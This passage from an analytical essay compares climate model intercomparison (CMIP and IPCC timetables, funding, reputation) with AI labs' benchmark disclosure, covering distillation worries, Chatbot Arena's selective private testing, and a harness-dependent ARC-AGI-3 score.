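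The public has to take most of this on trust, because the accusers hold the account records and haven't published them. The accusers also have a commercial interest in explaining away their competitors' progress. Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation, and Chinese officials told American ones in July that the technique is ordinary practice, but offered to act on proven theft. No court has ruled on the facts. But a lab's decision to publish its outputs would depend on what it believes, and the labs' behaviour suggests that they take the threat seriously. Anthropic says its newer defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The sources quoted by IBTimes UK claim that this sent the Chinese labs to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, a lab that exposes more than its rivals can expect to be copied more.

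If a shared test round had fifty test sets of 500 questions each, publishing every answer would release 25,000 answers per model. That is far fewer than the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint but five times as many as the Shanghai researchers started from. The archive would also weaken the labs' legal position, because their terms bind customers who have accepted them, and someone downloading a file from a public server would not have accepted any terms unless the archive attached its own licence.

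The protocol could reduce the danger by publishing final answers without the reasoning, or by delaying the answers until the lab has replaced the model. Either would give outside researchers less to work with than CMIP's users have. A lab that refused to publish more than scores would have a legitimate reason, but it would be hard to tell whether it had others.

### Copying a climate model

Climate model output can also be used in a way that is close to distillation. An emulator is a statistical or machine-learning model that learns from a climate model's simulations to predict what the full model would produce, using a very small fraction of the computing. CMIP's archive is an obvious source of training data for emulators. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, initially trained ClimaX, a weather and climate model published in 2023, on CMIP6 output. The open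 licences allow this, and nobody treated it as an attack. When Durack worried about the American servers, his concern was that the country might find this kind of training harder.

The two fields react so differently to copying because they earn their income differently. An emulator reproduces only the behaviour in its training data, so it still depends on the original model for conditions outside that range, and it needs new simulations whenever the centre improves its physics. A distilled language model has similar weaknesses. But a climate centre does not live by charging people to run its model, so it keeps its income when someone copies it, and an emulator that makes its simulations useful to more people may even help it justify its budget. An AI lab may find the copy on sale within months at a lower price. If governments someday decided that cheap emulators let them manage with fewer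 full models, the centres might start to see copying as AI labs do.

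## Reputation and the risk of a poor result

A climate centre gives its output away, so what it gains from CMIP is mostly reputation. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe each phase as an "international rendez-vous" for almost all the major modelling groups. A group that wanted a voice there had to bring the latest version of its global model, which pushed centres to put more work into those models and less into simpler ones. A centre gains standing by taking part on time, even if its model isn't the best. But Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues did not ask centres why they had joined, so we can only guess how strong this motive was.

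### Credit and national standing

Individual modellers have had less to gain, and the organisers of CMIP6 tried to correct this. In *The Carrot or what is the benefit (CMIP6 CITE Letter 201806)* (2018), a data manager at the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) told modelling institutions that users could, for the first time in CMIP, credit the people who had produced the data. Each institution names a citation manager, who enters a list of authors before the files go online. The dataset then gets a digital object identifier, the permanent reference that journals use for articles, so researchers can cite it like a paper.

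The offer of data citation came too late to explain why anyone joined the earlier phases, and most centres had already committed to CMIP6 by then. The letter also went to institutions that had not yet named anyone for the job, so they were evidently not eager for the credit. Data citation probably makes taking part less thankless, but it is unlikely to have persuaded any centre to join.

National standing is a more plausible motive, especially for newcomers. *Climate Models* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, reports that the number of climate models has grown enormously since the panel began, but that they are still built largely by developed countries. A country that enters its own model in CMIP therefore joins a fairly small group.

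India contributed to CMIP6 with IITM-ESM, which the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune adapted from an American seasonal forecasting model to run long climate simulations. Indian officials have presented it as the country's first contribution of this kind. Brazil had earlier run CMIP5 experiments with the Brazilian Earth System Model. Miguel, Mahony and Monteiro (2019), in *"Infrastructural geopolitics" of climate knowledge*, discuss that model in relation to the divide between the richer countries that produce most climate projections and the poorer ones that have to use them. In their account, Brazil built the model partly to become a producer of projections.

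Both countries also had practical reasons to want a model. India needs good simulations of the monsoon, which many global models handle badly, and Brazil has the Amazon. But a country could use its model at home without submitting results to CMIP. Taking part shows foreign scientists that the country has a model, so prestige does seem to be part of the motive. Prestige explains much less about why NCAR or the Met Office takes part, because their reputations would survive missing a phase.

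### What a model that warms too fast costs its makers

CMIP could damage a centre's reputation as well as build it, since anyone can download a bad simulation. But the way researchers use the archive protects the weaker models. Studies of future climate often give every model equal weight in an average, which the climate scientist Reto Knutti called "model democracy". A model that projects 2°C more warming than the others would raise the average of 50 models by only 0.04°C, and few readers of that average would learn which model it was.

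Weighting all models equally has well-known faults. Models share code and ideas, so several may amount to one model counted several times, and some match the observations much better than others. Averaging can also hide results that the models agree on. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues point out that many models project drying in the subtropics, but at slightly different latitudes, so the average partly cancels it out. In 2017, Knutti and others proposed giving more weight to models that perform well and are less closely related to the rest, but researchers still disagree about whether to use such schemes more often.

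CMIP6 tested this tolerance. A climate model is usually summarised by its climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) reports values from 1.8°C to 5.6°C for 27 of the new models. Ten were above 4.5°C, which the IPCC had for years treated as the top of the likely range. Some of the highest values came from leading centres, including the Met Office, NCAR and the Canadian modelling centre.

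The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5°C to 4°C. It found that some of the high-sensitivity models were less consistent with recent warming and with evidence about past climates. If ten models out of 50 each run 1.5°C too hot, they raise the plain average by 0.3°C. For its main projections of global temperature, the report therefore combined the simulations with observed warming and its own estimate of sensitivity, instead of using a plain average. It was the first IPCC report to do this consistently.

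They did not exclude the hot models, though. For many regional results they compared models at the same level of global warming, say 2°C, instead of in the same year. A hot model could then contribute its pattern of rainfall at 2°C, and reaching that level decades early did not distort the result. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned in a *Nature* comment, *Climate simulations*, that many other researchers were still giving all the models equal weight in their averages.

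There is no public record of a centre losing money, staff or its place in CMIP because its model warmed too much. This is only weak evidence that a poor result does no harm, since a funder could quietly give less next time. But the centres didn't behave as if they had much to fear. NCAR's scientists put the problem in the title of a 2019 paper, *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)*. *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues, 2022) then traced part of the high sensitivity to the model's treatment of clouds, including an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals. Correcting the treatment lowered the sensitivity from above 5°C to about 4°C.

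Centres still care how their models look. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology tuned its CMIP6 model to a sensitivity of about 3°C to match observations better, because the previous version had warmed faster than the real world. The institute was open about the tuning.

CMIP publishes no ranking of models, and centres that contribute get the same place in its archive however well their models perform. If weighting models by performance became routine, poor results would harm centres more, and they would have a stronger reason to tune their models to the observations used to set the weights.

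### Scores as sales material

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that AI labs use coding scores to promote new models and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. A good result is therefore worth far more to a lab than to a climate centre. Labs will publish good results without encouragement, and they have plenty of reason to make sure the results are good. Buyers usually want to know which model is best, and only one lab can be first.

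The best-documented case of selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry method to convert the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.

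Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under anonymous labels, saw the scores privately and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main site. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

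Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points (a standard error of 10, or roughly a published margin of plus or minus 20), the higher of two identical models' scores will be about 6 points above their true level on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points above.

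Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice without telling the operators. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's operators disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive after release. They pointed out that the margins of error on the two identical entries overlapped. They also denied favouring anyone, saying that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had helped Cohere, where the paper's lead authors work, to test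 nine unreleased models that year.

The operators have the stronger case on the size of the effect. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is not much help, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, and the operators say the spread it assumed was arbitrary. Cohere also competes with the companies it was criticising. But the paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and its central observation, that developers could see their scores before deciding which version to release, was never really in dispute. LMArena says this is good because it helps developers find their best model.

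That defence works only if the version on the leaderboard is the one that customers get, which was not the case for Llama 4. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from the leaderboard's operators that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customised to appeal to human voters. TechCrunch reported that the ordinary version later came 32nd. Critics accused Meta of cheating, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the company had fudged its results, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. No climate centre has faced similar accusations over a hot model.

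Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that lists a model shortly before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. If a model has been through private testing, its score is preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. A developer can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any they like. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be permanent and for a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time.

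### One model, two scores

Labs can also choose the conditions of a test, as the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's model and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

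| Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | Standard | 7.8% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table comparing Astra's score of 99.9% with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. A footnote explains that Astra ran with a harness that changes two settings, but not that the other two models ran without it. On the standard harness Astra still scored twice as high as Opus 5, so OpenAI had a real lead, but it advertised a much bigger one. TNW admits that its own first report repeated the comparison without the caveat.

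OpenAI had already defended its choice in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and customers can use the same features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* accepts that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model, but adds that Opus 5 would probably also do better in its own developer's software. According to TNW, Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it ran in a harness that Nvidia built. Either harness could give a fair comparison if every model used it. ARC Prize will now publish both results for each model, with labels.

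The announcement contains other signs that these numbers can shift. It gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. According to a Fortune investigation that TNW summarises, OpenAI changed five figures after publication, not all of them in its own favour, and told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. In its footnotes, OpenAI also says that Anthropic changed two tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. This is a rival's description, but it suggests that both labs adjust tests.

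Astra was not an isolated case. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained that four labs had released models in one week and published coding scores with very little about the tools, prompts and methods behind them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two months later, the commentator thezvi called its charts "somewhat selected" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and noted that some showed only OpenAI's models.

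### Why silence ought to look bad

Economists argue that none of this should matter much, because buyers will infer that a seller who keeps quiet has poor goods. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, nearly all of them will. This is called unravelling.

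Suppose five labs have taken the same test and scored 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Buyers know the five scores but not which lab got which. They assume that any lab that doesn't disclose its score has the average score of all the labs that don't.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every lab as a 70. The lab with 90 gains 20 points by publishing, so it does.
2. The four silent labs now average 65. The lab with 80 gains 15 by publishing.
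3. The remaining three average 60, and the lab with 70 gains 10.
4. The last two average 55, and the lab with 60 gains 5.
5. Only the lab with 50 is left. Buyers now know its score anyway, so it makes no difference whether it publishes.

No law or sponsor is needed. Each lab publishes to avoid being lumped in with the labs below it.

Now suppose that publishing costs a lab as much as losing 8 points would, perhaps because it delays a release or reveals something to rivals. The labs with 90, 80 and 70 still gain more than 8, so they publish. The lab with 60 would gain only 5, so it stays silent, and so does the lab with 50. Buyers treat both as a 55, which flatters one and is unfair to the other. The higher the cost, the further up the list the silence goes:

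| Cost of publishing | Labs that stay silent | Score buyers give them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 50 | 50 |
| 5 to 10 | 60, 50 | 55 |
| 10 to 15 | 70, 60, 50 | 60 |
| 15 to 20 | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 65 |
| Over 20 | All five | 70 |

Real markets look more like the version with a cost. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied American salad dressings before nutrition labels became compulsory. All the low-fat dressings carried a label, while most of the fattiest did not.

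### Why it breaks down for AI

Unravelling depends above all on everyone taking the same test. If each of the five labs can find a respectable test on which it scores 90, all five will publish a 90 and buyers will learn nothing. Every lab will also leave out its results on dozens of other tests, so buyers can't hold a missing score against any one lab. The same problem arises if the labs run the same test but each chooses its own harness.

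Buyers must also know that a silent lab has a score to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that otherwise those with poor results can stay silent and pass for those with none. Suppose there are ten labs and publishing is free. Five labs have never run the test and would average 70. The other five have run it and scored 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If the top three publish, buyers would expect a silent lab to score (5 × 70 + 60 + 50) ÷ 7, or about 66, so the lab with 60 does better by keeping quiet. Readers of the labs' safety reports are in the same position, because they can't tell whether a missing result was withheld or never existed.

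In Milgrom's model, sellers can leave things out, but what they report is true and means what it appears to mean. Astra's 99.9% was true but didn't mean what a reader of the table would naturally suppose. Milgrom's argument also needs buyers to be suspicious enough of missing results, and people often aren't. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players who received no information consistently guessed that the hidden number was better than it was. Buyers also have to care about the score. A company choosing a coding assistant may never ask how the model does on a test of dangerous knowledge, in which case the lab loses no sale by leaving the result out.

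Where these conditions roughly hold, labs do publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI's announcement shows that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. It also shows Astra behind on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Rivals report these scores and customers look for them, so people would notice if a lab left them out, and the omission would hide little. This would explain why almost every leading lab reports the standard capability benchmarks while few report the safety ones, although another reason may be that labs spend less effort on safety tests.

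A shared evaluation protocol would restore many of the conditions that unravelling needs, at least among its members. A buyer would still have to notice that a lab had not joined and ask why, but that is easier than spotting a missing row in a table of forty. Joining would still have a cost, and in the example a cost of 8 points would keep out the two lowest-scoring labs. If the tests measured safety, the public would most need to see those labs' results.

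## Relevance to IPCC assessments

Governments learn what climate models project mainly from the IPCC's reports, and models usually get into those reports through CMIP. A centre that doesn't take part in CMIP can still publish its own papers, but its model will be missing from most of the comparisons that the IPCC relies on.

### How a model gets into a report

The IPCC runs no climate models. Its authors are volunteers who, as the IPCC describes it, assess thousands of newly published papers each year, and a full assessment comes out every five to seven years. A centre's simulations reach them in steps:

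1. The centre runs the CMIP experiments and publishes the output in the common format.
2. Researchers download the output of many models and publish papers that compare them.
3. The IPCC's authors assess those papers. They also draw some figures of their own straight from the archive.
4. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

If the archive holds 40 models and one centre's model is missing, a researcher who wants to include it has to ask the centre for its files, convert them, and check that the centre ran the same experiment with the same inputs. Few will do this to add one line to a graph, so the model is left out of the graphs that show the range of all the models. The IPCC's authors can still cite papers about the model, and the centre's scientists can still become IPCC authors, because governments and observer organisations nominate authors without regard to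 CMIP.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues count seven figures in the summary for policymakers of the Fourth Assessment Report (2007), four of them based on CMIP results. The other three showed measured changes and estimates of what was driving them, so practically all the climate simulations in the summary came from CMIP.

### How the timetables came together

The IPCC wanted comparable simulations before CMIP existed. For its first report, in 1990, it had to use very simple models for its emissions scenarios because computers couldn't yet run them in full climate models. A 1992 supplement compared how four coupled models warmed as carbon dioxide gradually doubled, and CMIP2 later asked every group for the same kind of run.

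For the IPCC's third report, in 2001, most modelling groups had time to simulate only two of the 40 new emissions scenarios it had commissioned, because it had not approved them until 2000. The report called for simulations of more scenarios, so the organisers of CMIP3 included three in the experiments and started early enough for the fourth report. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues write that supplying the IPCC had been a side objective of CMIP's earlier phases but was now central.

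After the heavy demands of CMIP5, modellers tried to tie CMIP less closely to IPCC assessments. They organised CMIP6 around three scientific questions, including where the models' systematic errors come from, and moved the scenarios out of the compulsory core into a voluntary MIP.

This didn't relieve the pressure much. In 2022 CMIP's project office surveyed people who had worked with CMIP6 and received 318 replies. *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) reports that dissatisfaction with the design centred on its timing relative to the IPCC and on the pressure to meet the Sixth Assessment's deadlines. The most common complaint in the whole survey was that the input data came late. 45% of respondents were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with this, and the delays most affected the scenario runs, which the IPCC was waiting for. By contrast, 87% were satisfied with the choice of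 DECK experiments.

Many of the survey's respondents only analysed CMIP output, and 85% came from high-income countries, so the results do not represent the views of modelling centres alone. Respondents asked for the standard experiments and scenarios to stay aligned with the IPCC, and for the specialised MIPs to run on their own timetables.

### The Fast Track surveys

CMIP7 follows that advice fairly closely. Only the MIP experiments in the Assessment Fast Track are tied to the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), and the rest can run on their own schedules. The organisers twice asked the centres about their plans while choosing the experiments.

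All 25 respondents to the first survey, in January 2024, said they planned to contribute to CMIP7, according to the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024). The office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) reports that 27 of 28 respondents to the second survey, in March, planned to take part in the Fast Track, with data due by the end of 2026. Eighteen of the 27 planned to use a newer model than in CMIP6, three planned to use a model of the CMIP6 generation, and six planned to use both.

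The responses look close to unanimous, but the respondents were self-selected. CMIP6 had 49 modelling groups, and any that had already decided to skip the next phase had little reason to respond. Stating a plan also doesn't commit a group to it. Respondents expressed more reservations in their comments than in their answers. One group was willing to contribute to AR7 but thought that the proposed timeline would make it hard to advance the IPCC cycle and the science "at the same time". Another said that the date was too early for its model development. A third wanted to limit the burden of the Fast Track so that it could work on a future version of its model.

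### Where delivery stands

The work has run late. According to the *2025-10-29 update* (2025) from input4MIPs, which distributes the common input data, centres were to receive the inputs for the highest and lowest of the seven emissions pathways by January 2026. These were the two most urgent scenarios, and groups that study regional climate, impacts and ice sheets needed the results by July to finish their own work in time for AR7.

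CMIP's notices to the centres record the faults and delays that followed. In February the organisers corrected a fault in the historical ozone data and asked the centres that use it to repeat their historical runs if they could. One release of the scenario emissions had zeros in place of the fire emissions. The last inputs for the two scenarios arrived in April. That month the impact modellers wrote to the centres that they had not yet given up hope of being in time for AR7. The archive was due to open for CMIP7 data on 11 May but opened in early June, and the first data had yet to appear.

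*All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar held on 16 November by the European ocean-modelling project EERIE, covered findings from data that the Met Office and other centres had submitted to the archive or were about to submit. It is unclear how many of the 30-odd centres will meet the end-of-year target.

CLIVAR, the World Climate Research Programme's project on the oceans and climate, will hold a workshop in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo from 6 to 8 January 2027 to analyse whatever simulations are available by then. The organisers hope it will lead to papers within about nine weeks, before what they say is the AR7 deadline of 15 March.

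The deadline may not hold, however. CMIP says it can't fix its timeline until the IPCC approves the schedule for the AR7 volume on physical science. In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time since 2024 to agree on dates for the reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule* (2026). Several countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out in 2029, and argue that a faster schedule would overload reviewers. cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a Swiss agency report, describes the same countries, along with China, as big fossil-fuel producers trying to delay the findings. The next session is in March 2027, the same month as the deadline. Centres may turn out to have another year, so some may be hurrying unnecessarily and late ones may still be included.

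### Is this why centres take part?

The IPCC's influence explains which experiments centres run, and when, better than it explains why they joined CMIP. Almost every atmospheric group joined AMIP, although it was not timed for an IPCC report. But in January 2024, the scenarios were the only item that every respondent planned to run. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues consider scenarios of little use for understanding climate processes, because each one combines many assumptions, which makes the results hard to interpret. Centres that cared only about the science would probably have put another experiment first.

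But centres also have domestic reasons to run scenarios. National climate services need them, and the historical and scenario runs are by far the most downloaded CMIP data (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025, *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data*). The Met Office would surely still run some scenarios for the British government if the IPCC closed. Neither of the 2024 surveys included a question about what centres would do without the IPCC, so it is difficult to say how much of the effort is for the IPCC.

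### The complaint that the tie distorts research

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues think that CMIP, which developed around the IPCC's needs, has skewed climate science. They distinguish efficiency (doing a task with little waste) from effectiveness (choosing the right task). CMIP has clearly made the work more efficient, since laboratories no longer have to design their own experiments and prepare their own inputs. But it has concentrated the field on the largest and most detailed models, which are hard to understand, and researchers might learn more by comparing these with simpler ones. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues consider it an open question whether this was the most effective use of limited computing time.

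IPCC assessments also inherit a weakness from CMIP. Its models come from centres that volunteered, and nobody chose the models to cover the full range of what might happen. Some scientists therefore treat the spread of results as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since even when 40 models agree, one that nobody built might have disagreed.

The argument about distortion is hard to test because there is no climate science that developed without CMIP to compare against. The IPCC also still uses simple models, and its sixth report used them alongside the CMIP simulations to project global temperature. But CMIP's organisers accept part of the criticism. Hewitt and colleagues, several of whom are organisers, write that a consultation found it unsustainable for centres to continue as in previous phases. They propose a regular data service with its own funding, which would extend the historical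 simulations every year and update the scenarios every five years. The updates would be timed to match the Global Stocktake, in which countries assess their collective progress towards the Paris Agreement's goals. The research MIPs would continue separately.

### The nearest equivalents for AI

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" became prominent around the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Soon afterwards, *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, an opinion piece from the American free-market think tank CEI, warned that such a body could end up approving models before they went on sale, and that governments could pack its author teams with allies. The bodies created since then have no power over any lab.

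The International AI Safety Report grew out of that summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, including an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Governments do not have to approve its text line by line, as they do for the IPCC.

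The United Nations has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, though the United States voted against the appointments. The panel's job is to write a yearly report for a UN conference on AI governance. Like Bengio's report, it will synthesise existing research, and the panel cannot require a lab to hand over data.

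Both bodies therefore resemble the IPCC in relying on other people's work. Climate modelling centres produce the simulations and mostly leave the analysis to others, whereas AI labs produce both the models and many of the tests of them. The safety report uses preprints and company documents as well as peer-reviewed papers, because journals publish too slowly to keep up with the subject. Its 2026 edition notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That finding depends heavily on the developers' own testing. The 2025 edition opened with a late note from Bengio about OpenAI's o3, whose striking test scores came out after the report was written and before the public could use the model.

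Labs supply evidence, but each decides what to release and when. Assessors have no archive like CMIP's to draw on, and the 2025 edition described it as a problem that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments and outside researchers do.

### Would a lab that declined lose its place?

A lab that stayed out of a shared test round would still appear in these assessments. Outsiders can't run most centres' climate models, because even with the code they would need a supercomputer and a team that knew the model. But academics and testing companies can buy access to released language models or, if the developer has published the weights (the numbers that define a model), run them on their own machines. Assessors can cite these outside results without the lab's consent, and would use them for a lab that refused to join.

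The fifth lab might dislike those scores, because an outside tester may use a harness that doesn't suit its model. A say in the test conditions is therefore a modest reason to join. But the lab could get much the same benefit by publishing its own scores beside the tester's, as labs already do.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, or a commercial one with its safeguards removed, unless the developer lets them. If a lab refused, the assessment would have a gap, but the lab probably wouldn't mind. A climate centre wants its model in an IPCC report because inclusion shows that the model matters. A safety assessment would mention a lab's unsafeguarded model mainly because it could do something dangerous, and few companies would make an effort to be included for that reason.

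AI assessors should use every reliable result and print a table of the labs invited to the round, with a blank beside any that refused. The table would show why a result was missing, whereas system cards leave unclear whether a missing result means that nobody ran the test. The assessors could instead base their main comparisons only on results from the shared protocol, which might give labs the kind of incentive to take part that the IPCC gives modelling centres. But the IPCC's authors leave out absent models because they have no comparable data on them, whereas AI assessors would be discarding good evidence to punish a lab, and their readers would be worse informed.

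Timing would also be difficult. A yearly report is quick by the IPCC's standards but slow for AI, and Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 to keep up. A lab that releases a new model every few months might find that the assessment describes a model it no longer sells. If the protocol fixed a date for each round, labs would have to test whatever model they had on that date, and their engineers might well face the same pressure that climate modellers faced from the Sixth Assessment's deadlines.

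## Funders' expectations and who could set them for AI companies

The IPCC influences which experiments a centre runs, but national governments pay for them. A centre can turn down CMIP more easily than it can turn down the ministry that pays its staff and buys its supercomputer, and some ministries have paid specifically for CMIP.

### A grant in Germany and a contract in Britain

Germany funded its CMIP6 work separately. According to DKRZ's *Climate simulations for the model intercomparison project CMIP6*, the federal research ministry funded the German contribution at every stage, from setting up the simulations to publishing the output. Scientists at five institutions, including the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology and the national weather service, ran the experiments. In 2019 alone they used about 1.2 million node hours (a node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer).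 They simulated 13,000 years in all and had published about 1.1 petabytes of data by April 2020.

The compulsory part of CMIP6 came to about 1,000 simulated years per model. German modellers used three model configurations for the scenario runs, so the compulsory experiments would account for roughly 3,000 of their 13,000 years, and the rest must have been scenarios, specialised experiments and repeats. Outside scrutiny of a model is a good enough reason to publish the standard runs, but it doesn't explain why a centre would do four times as much. A grant for CMIP does explain it, because the grant is a selective incentive in Olson's sense and covers most of the cost of contributing.

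It is hard to tell from outside whether the funder or the institutes wanted the work more. Research ministries usually fund what scientists propose, so the German institutes may have asked for the money without needing any persuading.

The British government funds a climate research programme at the Met Office Hadley Centre, the country's main climate modelling centre, through a standing contract. *Economic Benefit Realisation and Evaluation of the Met Office Hadley Centre Climate* (Meiske, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the programme for the government. The programme comes up for renewal every three years, and the 2018–21 round cost £57.6 million. The government set four research questions for that round, on present weather and climate risks, future risks under different emissions, the case for cutting emissions early, and adaptation. None of them was about comparing climate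 models.

CMIP is a way of answering such questions. The Met Office wrote its plan for 2024–27 with government departments and an independent group of scientific reviewers. The science produced under the plan is meant to support Britain's contribution to the next IPCC assessment, and the Met Office lists CMIP7 among the projects already under way. A Met Office advertisement for an Earth system modeller describes a role that focuses on running and analysing the CMIP7 Fast Track experiments, so whoever takes the job has little choice about working on CMIP7.

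The energy department, DESNZ (2023), commissioned the government's first quantitative evaluation of the programme to check that it was worth the money. Meiske and colleagues counted the Hadley Centre's leading roles in the IPCC and CMIP as evidence that it had raised Britain's standing in climate science. They say their findings were meant to help the Met Office and its sponsoring department prepare for the next Spending Review, in which the Treasury divides up public money. If the Hadley Centre had left CMIP, it would have had less evidence of its value to present in that review.

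For the British government, CMIP seems to be a useful by-product of a contract it would want anyway. The evaluation's headline figure is that the programme returned at least £33 for every £1 spent. This is the median result of six models that depend heavily on assumptions, and the average ranges from £1.5 billion to £6.0 billion depending on whether it includes one outlier. The benefits counted come from carbon budgets, measures to cut emissions, and adaptation. CMIP appears under international standing, which is not included in the calculation.

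The same national budgets also pay many of the people who design CMIP. According to the funding statement in Hewitt and colleagues, the Hadley Centre programme funded Hewitt's work, French national programmes funded a colleague's in Paris, and the US Department of Energy funded that of two colleagues at Livermore. Britain also hosts CMIP's international project office, according to TerraFIRMA's *UK National Climate Science Partnership*, and a host government would look odd if its own modelling centre did not take part.

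### What centres say about their funders

Centres have said little in public about how much their funders matter to them. In the CMIP International Project Office's January 2024 survey, one group wrote that it was trying to get extra local money for CMIP7, arguing in part that the new experiments, in which the model calculates carbon dioxide levels from emissions, would add to CMIP6 instead of repeating it. This group was using CMIP to persuade its funder, rather than being pushed into CMIP by it. Another group said it couldn't run every experiment, partly because it was a national agency with a set remit. A funder's expectations can therefore limit what a centre contributes as well as encourage it.

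WCRP's 2022 *CMIP Community next steps survey* asked people who had worked with CMIP6 how critical taking part was to an institution's "mission, funding and/or internal or external priorities". The question combines several motives, so even a reply of "very critical" wouldn't show that funding was the reason.

### The United States since 2025

A funder that changed its mind would provide better evidence. The United States has offered a near example since 2025, when the Trump administration began cutting climate research. Four American groups usually contribute to CMIP, each funded by a different agency, and during 2026 they ended up in quite different positions.

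The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was the most settled. John Dunne, who works there and co-chairs the panel that runs CMIP, told Harvey in March 2026 that the laboratory would continue "based on what we've been funded for by Congress" until someone instructed it otherwise. He had the administration's approval to attend a CMIP workshop in Kyoto. But more than 2,000 people left NOAA in 2025, including some of the modellers who would have helped with the simulations, and Dunne expected a scramble to cover the missing skills.

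NASA had made a vaguer commitment. A spokesperson confirmed to Harvey that the agency's scientists would be represented in CMIP7, but did not promise that they would run any particular experiment. The month before, the White House had withheld money for NASA's science missions even though Congress had approved it in January. In 2025, the government had also ended the lease on the New York offices of NASA's modelling group, the Goddard Institute for Space Studies. Sobel (2026), in *Cuts, evictions, and job losses*, writes from Columbia University, the institute's neighbour. In November he described a system of science funding run largely by scientists as "under siege" from politicians, and called what comes next an open question.

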